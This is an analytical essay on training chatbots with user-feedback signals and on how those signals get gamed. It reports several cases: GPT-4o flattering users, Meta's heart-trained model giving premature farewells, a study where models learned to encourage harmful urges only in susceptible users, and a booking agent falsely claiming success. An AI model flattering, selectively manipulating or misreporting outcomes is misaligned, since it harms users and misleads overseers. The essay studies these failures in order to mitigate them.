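Users who rate a response, like users who ask for a reminder, tell the company directly what it would otherwise have to infer from their behaviour. A thumbs-down has fewer innocent explanations than a regeneration or a follow-up. It usually means that something went wrong, as OpenAI noted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

A satisfied user can also rate an answer and leave. A complete recipe can earn a thumbs-up this way, but a reward for follow-ups would give it nothing unless the user wrote again. Training on ratings therefore doesn't directly favour answers that hint at more to come or recipes that omit cooking times.

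Ratings also correlate with retention. Han and colleagues checked which users of Meta's assistant were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day, adjusting for things like how many messages they had sent that day. Users who left hearts were more likely to have stayed, as were users who gave thumbs up, though to a lesser extent. Users who gave thumbs down were less likely to have stayed. But people who like a product both praise it and keep using it, so the correlation doesn't show that an answer designed to get a heart will bring anyone back.

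### Few ratings, from unusual users

Few people rate chatbot responses. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that 372 programmers at Google exchanged about 36,000 turns with a coding assistant called Cider Chat over nine weeks but rated only about 200 of them, or 0.6%. A company with hundreds of millions of users can still collect enough ratings to train on. Han and colleagues, for example, had 100,000 heart reactions.

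A larger sample doesn't help if the people who rate differ from those who don't. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) reports that raters are mostly very satisfied or very dissatisfied, and that a simple average of their ratings can be 40 to 50 percentage points away from the system's true quality.

An invented example shows how the error gets so large. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 users are satisfied, and 1% of them give a thumbs-up, which makes 80. Of the 2,000 dissatisfied users, 6% give a thumbs-down, which makes 120. Only 40% of the ratings are positive, although 80% of users are satisfied. In general, if a share q of users are satisfied, satisfied users rate with probability a and dissatisfied users with probability b, the positive share of ratings is

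s = qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

The company knows s and wants q, but it can't calculate q from the ratings alone because they don't show how a compares with b. The study on selection bias had this problem with simulated feedback, where statistical methods that started with only weak assumptions still missed the true average by 22 to 33 points.

If a and b stay the same, a company can still use ratings to compare two versions of its chatbot, because s rises with q. But training can change a. The number of thumbs-ups per user is qa, so a chatbot can raise it either by satisfying more people or by getting more of the satisfied ones to press the button, for example by ending each answer with a cheerful request for a thumbs-up.

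Users also rate responses before seeing the results. The tenant may give her letter a thumbs-up after reading it, days before her landlord responds, so she is rating how convincing it sounds.

### Meta's heart reactions

Han and colleagues published the most detailed account of what happens when a company trains on a rating. The rating is a heart, which users add by holding down a message and choosing it from a menu. The researchers call hearts implicit, but they count as explicit ratings here because users leave them only to express a reaction.

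The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether an answer would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Training for all three put a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward, which predicted annotators' preferences, and 0.3 on a safety reward. The weight on the heart reward was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live A/B test, each version received at least a million user messages.

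| Weight on hearts | Hearts, compared with weight 0 | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Answers containing "bye" | Length, compared with weight 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% | +1% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% | −2% |

Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of answers, so even the 28% rise meant only about 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers. The 95% confidence intervals for the rise are 0.7% to 18.7% with the smaller weight and 18.7% to 37.4% with the larger. These intervals are probably too narrow because the calculation treats every message as independent, even though one user can leave many hearts.

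Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score's zero point is arbitrary. Meta trained the helpfulness model by comparing the scores of paired answers, so only differences between scores are meaningful. The difference of 0.25 between the first and last rows implies that annotators would prefer the answer from the version without hearts about 56% of the time. For the middle row, the figure is about 52%. If the reward model's predictions are right, the loss of helpfulness is real but modest.

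The most visible change was that answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The model that predicted hearts was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so Han and colleagues considered it useful only for tone and style. It also gave low scores to justified refusals. Filtering its training data barely reduced this problem, and they relied on the safety reward to counteract it.

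### A reward for saying goodbye

Training on hearts also led the model to end conversations. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many closing questions, such as "How can I help you further?" The version with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, mostly when the user's message was unclear. In one published example, a user greets the assistant, and the high-scoring reply says it was nice to chat and wishes the user a wonderful day.

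This happened because people often leave a heart as a friendly way to end a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. In the logged conversations, the farewell and the heart both came at the end because the user was ready to leave. The reward model learned to associate farewells with hearts, and after training, the chatbot said goodbye to users who had just started a conversation.

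Chai's continuation label should have the opposite effect and make a chatbot try to prolong conversations, since it penalises polite farewells. Neither reward depends on whether the user wants to go. In another of Meta's examples, a user mentions having a bad day. In the ordinary answer, the chatbot asks what happened. In the answer with the higher heart score, it instead offers reassurance and a list of support resources, which may feel kind but does less to invite an unhappy person to talk.

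The farewells explain little of the 28% rise in hearts. Even if adding "bye" doubled an answer's chance of a heart, raising the share of answers that include it from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to total hearts. Most of the rise must have come from something else, probably the warmer tone. Counting a known trick is therefore a poor way to estimate how far a model has moved towards pleasing people, because a word search can't measure warmth.

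Han and colleagues limited the problem by trying several weights and preferring a smaller one. As a stricter remedy for the future, they suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. An untimely goodbye should fail that condition, but a flattering answer that annotators also like would pass.

A heart applies to one answer, so it doesn't show which of two answers to the same message was better, but this possible weakness turned out to matter less. To test it, the researchers took a public dataset of annotators' choices between pairs of answers, kept one answer from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these separate answers was only 3% less accurate at choosing between pairs than one trained on the full pairs. Labels on single answers are therefore a workable way to train a reward model, provided that they measure the right thing.

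### Longer answers and bold text

Answer length barely changed in Meta's experiment because the researchers made sure before training that the heart-predicting model's scores correlated only weakly with length (0.10). They did this because training can magnify even a small preference for longer text. The result shows that a rating reward needn't make answers longer, though not what would have happened without the check.

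Ratings in general favour longer answers, though less strongly than people often assume. The best current evidence comes from Compar:IA, a French government site where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes to estimate how the odds of winning depend on length, formatting and vocabulary, after allowing for which models wrote the answers.

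An answer that was longer than its rival by one standard deviation (a typical difference between two answers) had 8.3% higher odds of winning. In an even contest, that raises its chance from 50% to 52%. More bold text went with 11.0% higher odds, and a more varied vocabulary with 16.8%. These effects are small, but when the researchers adjusted for all the features they had measured, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places in the rankings.

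Whether this is a bias depends on why people prefer the longer answer. The longer answer may be more complete, and Zilinskas and colleagues found no sign that their adjusted rankings measured capability better than the raw ones. But some voters may not read both answers. The platform's paper, *compar:IA* (2026), warns that they may judge by length, tone or formatting, although it doesn't measure how many do.

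The distinction becomes urgent in training, which can push length far beyond the usual range. If the same relation held there, an answer three standard deviations longer than its rival would win 56% of the time, even if its last two thirds added nothing. Real users would presumably lose patience at some point, but a reward model trained on ordinary answers might not predict when, because its training data would include few answers that long.

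Language models used as judges tend to favour longer replies even more than people do. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which tests spoken dialogue, people showed a 12.9% bias towards longer replies and language models showed a 17.3% bias. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, GPT-4o disagreed with people in 419 cases, and in 248 of them it picked a long answer where people preferred a concise one.

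In these studies, raters always compare two answers, so they can easily see which is longer. Someone giving a thumbs-up to a single answer has no shorter one to compare it with. The bias toward longer answers may therefore be weaker for thumbs and hearts, but it could also be stronger, because the rater can't see that a shorter answer would have been enough.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's problem with thumbs ratings was that its model flattered users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, praise users extravagantly, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. By 27 April, the company had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions. The next day, it began restoring an earlier version.

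In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account a few days later, it explained that the update had combined several changes, including new uses of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs data probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

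OpenAI therefore doesn't claim that thumbs ratings alone caused the episode, and it has published no experiment that removes them and keeps the other changes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a simpler account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. The two accounts are compatible, but OpenAI's leaves more room for the possibility that the changes interacted.

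OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. None of the tests before release specifically measured sycophancy, and expert testers didn't explicitly flag it, though some were concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI later said it had been wrong to give the A/B results more weight than its testers' sense that something was off.

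Four OpenAI employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily to this version, which the company called HH internally. OpenAI's own posts don't confirm this, and they give neither a return rate nor the length of the test. The claim is plausible, but nobody outside the company can check how large the effect was.

If it is correct, adding return visits to the launch criteria wouldn't have stopped this release. The flattery might have started to annoy users within a month, but a short test of daily returns can't measure that.

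The public reacted very differently from the test group, and many users complained immediately. People may enjoy flattery at first but tire of it after many answers. Or the users who complained online may have been atypical, and most others still enjoyed the compliments. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction will work better if the first explanation is right.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too quick to validate users and to prolong the conversation. At Meta, by contrast, the model trained on hearts kept ending conversations. This may be because people often use a heart to close a chat but don't use a thumbs-up in the same way, and because OpenAI changed several other things in the same update.

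Besides thumbs ratings, OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between two answers, which ChatGPT showed side by side millions of times a day, according to *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report excerpted on a personal blog. People involved said that early versions trained heavily this way didn't improve much on tests of science or reasoning, and that some staff had warned against overusing the signal. This account is second-hand, but it fits the Meta result, in which a rating reward mostly changed the model's manner.

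OpenAI's chief executive said the restored version was also too flattering, so the rollback reduced the problem without ending it. When OpenAI made a less validating model the default in August 2025, some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. When the company announced in 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, it said 0.1% of users were still choosing that model each day.

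### High ratings for conversations that may harm the user

Flattery that users notice is a relatively mild failure, because they can complain. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that could leave users worse off without their noticing. They call this disempowerment potential and divide it into three kinds. A chatbot may distort a user's beliefs, for example by agreeing that her neighbours are spying on her. It may make moral judgements for her, such as that her partner is toxic. Or it may take over personal decisions, for example by writing every message she sends to someone she is dating.

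Severe cases are rare. The most common severe kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025. To find out how users rate such conversations, the researchers used a language model to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, then compared the share of thumbs-up.

Conversations with each of the three kinds of potential disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within every subject area, so it doesn't occur only because people rate personal conversations more highly than technical ones.

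The ratings changed when there were signs that the harm had actually happened.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of thumbs-up, compared with average |
|---|---|
| The user has adopted a false belief | Higher |
| The user has accepted a moral judgement that isn't her own | Much lower |
| The user has acted against her own values | Much lower |

The difference probably depends on whether users find out that something went wrong. The last two signs are often expressions of regret. For example, a user sends a message the chatbot wrote, it goes badly, and she comes back to say that it didn't sound like her. Users who come to believe in a conspiracy don't have that realization. Most still held the belief at the end of the conversation, and they were grateful for it.

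Even the low ratings came only from people who returned to the same conversation. Someone who sends the message, regrets it and never reopens the chat leaves either no rating or the thumbs-up she gave before sending it.

The study has two important limits. First, nobody knows how users would have rated a more careful answer to the same message. A frightened person who wants confirmation might give a thumbs-up to any reply that takes her seriously. Second, users chose whether to rate, and the mix of people who do can change. The proportion of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, and one possible reason is that better models gave people fewer ordinary failures to complain about.

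High ratings for such conversations don't necessarily carry over to a trained model. The researchers tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invite disempowering replies, drew 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used the reward model to choose among them. Choosing from more answers barely changed how often the chosen answer was disempowering. The reward model was therefore safer than raw thumbs ratings would have been, but it gave no real protection against disempowering answers.

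### Training that targets susceptible users

The chatbot in Sharma and colleagues' data may not have learned to seek these ratings. An older experiment, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), tested what happens when a chatbot does. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by current standards, on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. They applied KTO in rounds, using each new version of the model to generate the conversations rated in the next round.

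In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about an urge to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs. Susceptible users gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged the urge, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their urges while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A small minority is enough because the model can tell the two groups apart. Suppose encouragement raises approval by 30 points among susceptible users and lowers it by 60 among the others. A model that has to treat everyone alike would lose by encouraging people, since the average change is

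0.02 × 30 − 0.98 × 60 = −58.2 points

If the model can recognise the susceptible users and encourages only them, the average rises by 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points. A smaller group reduces this gain and slows the learning, but does not change the direction of training. On a company's dashboard, the change would look like a slight improvement.

In the main experiment, background notes described the susceptible users as gullible or overdependent, which made them easy to spot. Williams and colleagues report that the result held without that description. A real chatbot has other clues to who is susceptible, including what it remembers from earlier conversations. OpenAI has said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that this happens broadly.

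Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the harmful behaviour. The model trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored the same as the original, as one would expect if the behaviour appears only with certain users and the benchmarks include none of them.

In another setting, simulated users rated the chatbot before they knew the outcome of their request. They asked it to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the error. They tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. That claim would fool anyone who rates the answer before checking for a ticket, not just gullible users.

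The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting this stopped the lies, but the model began talking users out of the trip instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York. Mixing in ordinary safety data had little effect on the chatbot therapist, even when it made up to three quarters of the training data. The safety data improved the benchmark scores, though, so the harmful model would have looked safer.

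The users in this experiment were all language models, partly because deliberately exposing real people to such a chatbot would be unethical. The researchers also chose situations in which they expected trouble. The experiment therefore can't show how many real users would reward harmful encouragement. It does show that a chatbot can learn to give such encouragement even if few users reward it, as long as it can recognise those users.

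Paid annotators offer some protection against this kind of targeting. A chatbot usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share, such as a preference for longer text. When users rate their own conversations, their messages reveal what each of them is worried about, and the chatbot can tailor its answers to those worries.

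## Which signals resist gaming, and how to combine them

A chatbot can raise its ratings, or improve any of the five usage signals, without helping anyone. Some of these measures are much harder to game than others, and the damage from gaming them varies. A dash in the table means that no company would want to push the signal in that direction.

| Signal | Behaviour rewarded when pushed up | Behaviour rewarded when pushed down | Control one answer has | Delay | Would users notice the gaming? | Evidence |
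|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regenerations | – | Passable first impressions, blandness, hidden errors, compliance with dangerous requests | High | Seconds | Blandness, slowly; hidden errors, no | Live selection test for the benefit; mostly inference for the gaming |
| Copied and kept text | Ready-made text, padding, plausible errors | – | High for copying, lower for keeping | Seconds for copying, up to months for keeping | Padding, often; security holes, rarely | Live training for code; inference for ordinary chat |
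| Conversation length | Good company, provocation, extra questions, clingy farewells | Complete answers, curtness | Medium | Minutes to hours | Quarrels and pleas, yes; cliffhangers, less often | Live selection tests at Chai; offline selection experiment on BlenderBot; user experiment with scripted farewells |
| Follow-up rate | Teasers, omissions, needless questions | Overlong answers, guessing instead of asking | Very high | Seconds to minutes | Frequent teasers, yes; silent omissions, no | Product observation; inference for training |
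| Return visits | Usefulness, habit, attachment | – | Low | Days to a month | Notifications, yes; attachment, often not | Mostly inference |
| Explicit ratings | Good answers, warmth, flattery, misplaced goodbyes | – | High | Seconds | Gushing praise, yes; agreement with a false belief, no | Live training experiment; training on simulated users; product observation |

### Ranking the signals

On an assistant that people use for work, kept text is the hardest signal to game, provided the company waits until the user has tried the text. Teasers and flattery won't make a programmer keep a function that crashes. But padding and security holes do survive, so the signal is still far from safe. Copy counts are easier to game because people copy text before they test it, and I'd rank them below ratings.

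Return visits rank second, but only for choosing between finished versions of a chatbot. Users have time to test the advice before they return, but that delay also makes return visits a poor signal to train on. Han and colleagues caution that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model than hearts.

Regenerations rank third, ahead of explicit ratings, though this is the most doubtful placing. We know how chatbots game ratings because companies and researchers have trained on them. Nobody seems to have published a reinforcement learning run that used regenerations alone, so they may look better only because they have been tested less. The structural reason to prefer them is that a chatbot has little to gain by gaming them. At Chai, about 80% of answers already got full marks under the retry label, and a chatbot trained on retries can't improve its score further once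 nobody objects. At Meta, only about 0.1% of messages got a heart, so a chatbot trained on hearts can keep raising its score by getting warmer.

Follow-up rate and conversation length should rank last, because a company would have to work out what each user wanted before it could choose whether to reward or penalize a higher number. With the other signals, it at least knows whether it wants the number to rise or fall.

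The ranking changes on companion apps. Kept text drops out because users have nothing to keep. Regenerations move to the top, since they don't reward hooks and did well in Chai's retention test. Conversation length becomes more informative because these users came to talk, and more so if the company counts only cheerful or substantial replies. Return visits fall from second place to near the bottom, since attachment is a stronger reason to come back to a character than to a tax assistant. Ratings also get riskier, because Meta's heart training had its largest effect in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward therefore changes the chatbot's manner most with the people most likely to become attached.

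People use general-purpose chatbots in both ways, so any fixed ranking will be wrong for some of their conversations.

### Why no imperfect proxy is completely safe

If every signal has some flaw, a company might hope to find a formula whose flaws can never do harm. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved that this is close to impossible. Their result concerns policies. A chatbot's policy is the full set of probabilities with which it gives each possible answer to each message. A proxy S is hackable with respect to the true benefit V if two policies π and π′ exist for which

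S(π) < S(π′) and V(π) > V(π′)

In other words, a change from π to π′ improves the proxy and harms the user.

Ranking individual answers correctly isn't enough to prevent this. Suppose a chatbot can write three letters for the tenant, with these invented values.

| Letter | Benefit V | Proxy S |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 10 | 10 |
| Solid | 6 | 4 |
| Useless | 0 | 0 |

The proxy ranks the letters correctly, but training on it would replace a reliable chatbot with an erratic one that benefits users less on average. A chatbot that always writes the solid letter has a benefit of 6 and a proxy score of 4. One that writes the excellent letter half the time and the useless one otherwise has an average benefit of 5 and an average proxy score of 5.

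Skalse and colleagues prove that when a chatbot can mix its answers in any proportions, a proxy is unhackable only if it gives every policy the same score, which makes it useless, or ranks all policies exactly as the true benefit does. This holds even among policies that already score well on the proxy, or among policies that are almost free of randomness. It also holds for combinations of signals, because a weighted sum of retries, hearts and return visits is still a proxy.

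The result is more encouraging when the set of policies is finite. As long as they don't all behave alike, some imperfect proxy exists that can't be hacked. If the company is choosing between three chatbots, each of which always writes one of the three letters, the proxy in the table always leads to the right choice. This is a reason to use signals for choosing between finished versions and to be warier of training on them. But the theorem guarantees only that some suitable proxy exists, and retention may not be one.

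A cleaning robot illustrates what a proxy can safely leave out. Three rooms are equally worth cleaning. If the robot is rewarded for two of them, no gain in reward can make the house worse. If it is rewarded only for the attic, it earns more for a clean attic than for a clean bedroom and kitchen, which together are worth twice as much. Roughly, an omission is harmless if everything omitted matters less in total than any single thing included. Usage signals are far from meeting this condition because they leave out whether the answer was true and whether the user is better off a year later.

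Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict. Under it, one misranked pair makes a proxy hackable even if training would never find that pair. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a weaker definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, in which a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true benefit under the starting policy but fully optimizing it leaves people worse off than at the start. The proxy for the three letters is not hackable by this definition, because its best policy is to write the excellent letter every time. The signal in the first section's teasing example is hackable, since it correlated with benefit at 0.97 but every unpenalized training step harmed users.

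In practice, it helps to restrict the policies that training can reach or to limit how strongly it optimizes the reward. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* is an example of the first approach. Its crude keyword reward adjusts a profile of the user, and the profile affects which stored memories the assistant retrieves. A wrong reward can make the assistant retrieve the wrong memory, but this can do much less harm than changing how the assistant talks to everyone.

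### Requiring two signals at once

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to be both useful and interesting, and the chatbot drafts a letter for a tenant. The company estimates how likely she is to copy the letter and how likely she is to send another message. It can average the two probabilities, or count the second only if the first is at least 60% (an invented threshold).

| Answer | Copies the letter | Writes again | Average | Follow-ups counted only if copying reaches 60% |
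|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete letter | 70% | 30% | 50 | 30 |
| Letter without the clause, ending in a teaser | 40% | 80% | 60 | 0 |
| Complete letter with a false legal deadline | 75% | 35% | 55 | 35 |

The average rewards the teaser because a gain in follow-ups can offset a loss in copying. The chatbot loses 30 points of copying and gains 50 points of follow-ups. Putting more than 62.5% of the weight on copying would reverse the result, but a teaser that lost fewer points of copying would still score higher under the new weights. Under the joint condition, a gain in one signal can't offset a loss in the other, so the teaser scores nothing.

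It fails on the third letter, which gives a false deadline. A firm deadline makes the letter sound stronger, so more people copy it, and some write again to ask what happens when the deadline passes. Neither signal measures whether the deadline is real. This letter scores higher than the accurate one on both signals, so any formula that rises with both will rank it above the accurate one. The condition would also let through a complete letter that ends by hinting at some other trick, because the hint wouldn't reduce copying.

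Only information from elsewhere can correct a shared blind spot. Reflection, a company that releases open-weight models, gives an example in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). During part of Beam's training, the model answered factual questions whose answers the company had already verified. It earned 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong one, so guessing earned more on average than declining only if the guess was more than 50% likely to be right. In the earlier repair-deadline example, where retry labels favoured guessing, the chatbot's guess was right 40% of the time. Under Beam's reward, that guess would earn 0.4 on average, less than the 0.5 for admitting ignorance.

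The company had to revise even this reward, because the model learned to exploit the first version. That version used five levels that distinguished confident from hedged answers, and the judge inferred confidence from the wording. The approach also requires questions with known answers, so it can't score most live conversations.

Beam's training also used joint conditions. For requests with a format rule, such as a maximum length, the model earned a reward only if a program confirmed that it had followed the rule and a judge confirmed that it had addressed the request. When only the program checked answers, the model found ways to avoid doing the task. For requests with many requirements, about 22 on average, the model earned a reward only if it met all of them. This produced more answers that met every requirement than averaging the scores did.

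The drawback is that rewards become scarce. If a model has an independent 95% chance of meeting each of 22 requirements, it meets them all 32% of the time. At 80% each, it meets them all less than 1% of the time and has little to learn from. Rewards based on usage events would be scarcer still, since few answers get both a heart and a copy. A company would therefore have to combine the predicted probabilities of these events and accept the reward models' errors.

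Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when helpfulness is also high. That would require scoring the same answer for both, which they apparently didn't do. They trained for hearts, helpfulness and safety as separate tasks, each with its own prompts, so the three weights never made one answer satisfy two rewards. The closest live test of combined usage signals is still Chai's, where adding continuation to the retry label brought no clear gain in retention.

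### Signals that pull in opposite directions

Training on hearts made Meta's chatbot end conversations, while training on a continuation label should make a chatbot prolong them. A company could add the two signals and hope the distortions cancel. In the notation of the first section, adding signals adds their gradients. The example below shows what the result might be, using invented values.

| Feature | Effect on hearts | Effect on continuation | Effect on the sum |
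|---|---|---|---|
| Saying goodbye | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Flattery | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Usefulness | +1 | +1 | +2 |

Combining the opposed signals removes the pressure on goodbyes but doubles the pressure to flatter, because the signals cancel only where they disagree. A company that chose them to fix one known problem may therefore make another worse. The chatbot also gets no guidance about when a goodbye is welcome.

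Reflection used two opposing penalties to stop its model Beam from asking too many questions. It had trained Beam on tasks in which a simulated user held back information that the model had to ask for, and Beam then began to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversation. The company added one automatic grader that penalized unnecessary content, including follow-up questions, and another that penalized withheld content, such as asking for clarification instead of answering. The first penalty alone might teach a model to say too little, and the second alone might teach it to say too much.

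Reflection multiplied the main reward by the penalties. If a good answer earns 0.8 and each grader's objection halves the reward, a needless question reduces it to 0.4, and withholding part of the answer as well reduces it to 0.2. Subtracting a fixed 0.1 would be weaker, because a teaser that gained more than 0.1 elsewhere would still raise the total reward. Reflection also measured how often each grader's objections matched human labels and gave the more accurate grader more influence.

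The penalties reduced both follow-up questions and clarifications, though the report gives no figures. They probably work best on behaviour that is visible in the text, such as an unnecessary question. A grader would need to know housing law to notice that a letter lacks the clause that gets landlords to act.

### Changing the reward as the chatbot changes

Companies can't list every trick in advance. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tried adding penalties while training was under way. Every five steps, a large language model looked at 32 recent answers and searched for repeated habits in those that the reward model favoured. It could then add one penalty to a list, and a smaller model checked every new answer against the list. The reward became

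r(x, y) = r_RM(x, y) − 0.5 × (number of penalties that apply)

where r_RM is the reward model's score for answer y to message x. Penalties that no longer applied to any sampled answer dropped off the list.

The researchers trained one model to act as a counsellor, with a reward model based on psychologists' preferences, and another to write short stories. They used separate benchmarks to check whether the answers had really improved.

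| Task and training | Best benchmark score | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. By the end, about 60% of the counsellor's replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The penalties helped substantially, but both models still finished below their best. Retraining the reward model on the habits the method had found didn't prevent gaming either.

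The method is best at catching repetition. Someone who reads 32 letters can see that they all end with a teaser, but not that some contain false deadlines, each a different one. The method also can't penalize a habit until it has spread, because a penalty needs evidence from at least two sets of answers.

People can catch changes that a fixed reward misses. Reflection collected new human ratings every two weeks on the latest model's answers to 200–300 prompts. Early on, raters' overall preference depended most on whether an answer covered everything, but as the model improved, staying focused came to matter more. A reward model trained only on the early ratings would probably have kept rewarding fuller answers after people began to prefer more focused ones. Reflection also subtracted a length penalty because its reward model gave longer answers higher scores.

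Neither project trained on live usage signals. Beam learned from judges and simulated users, and Baldo and colleagues used ready-made preference models. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) comes closer by training on real users' conversations and written feedback, but it uses a fixed dataset. It predicts major gains from training on live interactions and leaves safer reward models to future work. Cursor has trained on live interactions. Jackson and colleagues fixed the two known hacks there by changing the reward, but they haven't published a comparison of safeguards.

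### Limits and small weights

A company can use a signal as a limit instead of a target. For example, it could train a chatbot to complete tasks and add a penalty only when users regenerate more than 20% of answers. If the rate is 18%, the chatbot earns no extra reward for making its answers blander to reach 15%. The company can still use the signal to detect a collapse in quality.

A limit on lost usage protects the engagement hooks a product already has. Suppose a company refuses to release any version that reduces messages per user by more than 1%. If removing teaser endings cuts messages by 5%, the rule blocks that improvement. An upper limit on the share of answers with engagement hooks, measured by a test like EUDAIMONIA, avoids this problem but depends on the judge. Any limit can also become a target again if the chatbot is always just short of it.

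Another option is to give the signal a small weight. An equation in the *Beam Model Technical Report* helps explain when this works. If a share π of answers show some behaviour, and g is its advantage in reward over other answers (in standard deviations), then the log-odds L = log[π / (1 − π)] change during training at the rate

dL/dt ≈ 2κηgπ(1 − π)

where κη is a constant that the company estimates from one completed run. The behaviour spreads if g is positive and dies out if g is negative.

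Suppose a teaser gains 0.4 on the usage signal and loses 0.1 on helpfulness. If the usage signal has weight w, the net advantage is 0.4w − 0.1. When w is below 0.25, this is negative, so training makes teasers less common rather than just slowing their spread. But each kind of gaming has its own threshold, and one that doesn't reduce helpfulness spreads at any positive weight. Goodbyes became more common at both of the heart weights that Meta tried, so even the smaller weight was apparently too large to prevent this.

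The equation also implies that a behaviour spreads slowly at first. Its share of answers grows over 600 times as fast when half the answers show it as when 1% do. A short trial can therefore show no problem even when a longer run with the same weights would go badly wrong.

Reflection uses this to detect unwanted behaviours before training starts. It measures π and g from a few dozen sets of scored answers, then changes the reward if an unwanted behaviour has an advantage. Across 318 runs, a related equation's predictions of how much each part of the reward would rise had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual increases, compared with 0.46 for a simpler method. But nobody can measure the advantage of a trick that hasn't appeared in the sampled answers.

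### Waiting for the result

Some errors that users miss at first become clear later. The tenant doesn't notice the false deadline when she copies the letter, but she may find out about it when her landlord's lawyer replies. Instead of counting copies, the company could ask a random sample of users two weeks later whether their letters worked.

The sample needn't be large. Suppose the accurate letter gets the boiler repaired for 60% of tenants and the one with the false deadline for 45%. By the formula in the section on return visits, about 90 replies per version would make that gap two standard errors wide. With several hundred replies, the company would be unlikely to miss it. The company can't use a delayed check of this size to train a model answer by answer, but it can use one to stop a release that looked better on copying.

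How long to wait before surveying users depends on the error. A crash appears within minutes, a rejected letter within weeks and a security hole perhaps never, so someone still has to check a sample of answers for errors that users never discover. People who reply to a survey may also differ from those who don't. The survey stays an independent check only while the company keeps the replies out of training. Once they become a reward, the chatbot may learn to coach users to report success.

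### Keeping some users on an unoptimized model

Companies usually compare each new version with the one before it, which can hide a slow decline. Suppose every monthly release lowers the share of users who achieve what they came for by 0.3 percentage points, and each A/B test has a standard error of 0.5 points. No single test is likely to detect the harm, but after a year the loss is 3.6 points. If some users had stayed on a model that wasn't trained on usage signals, a test of the same size comparing them with users of the current model would show a gap of about seven standard errors.

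The company would have to choose these users at random and count everyone it originally assigned, including those who left. If it compared only the people still active after a year, driving away dissatisfied users would make a chatbot look better. The company also has to measure an outcome it didn't train on. A comparison based on conversation length would only confirm that the optimized chatbot holds longer conversations.

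An old model makes a poor control, because the new one will also have fresher knowledge and better reasoning. Training two copies of each release, with usage signals in the reward for only one, gives a fairer comparison. Meta did this for one A/B test by giving hearts no weight in the baseline, and Irvine and colleagues kept a group of Chai users on a version without a reward model for 30 days. Neither describes a permanent control group, and neither do Jackson and colleagues, who report A/B tests of Composer.

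Maintaining a second model costs money, and if usage training helps, the control group misses the improvement. But the group could be small, perhaps 1% of users, and comparing it with everyone else would still be the most direct way to find out whether a year of successful A/B tests had left people better off.

### What developers promise

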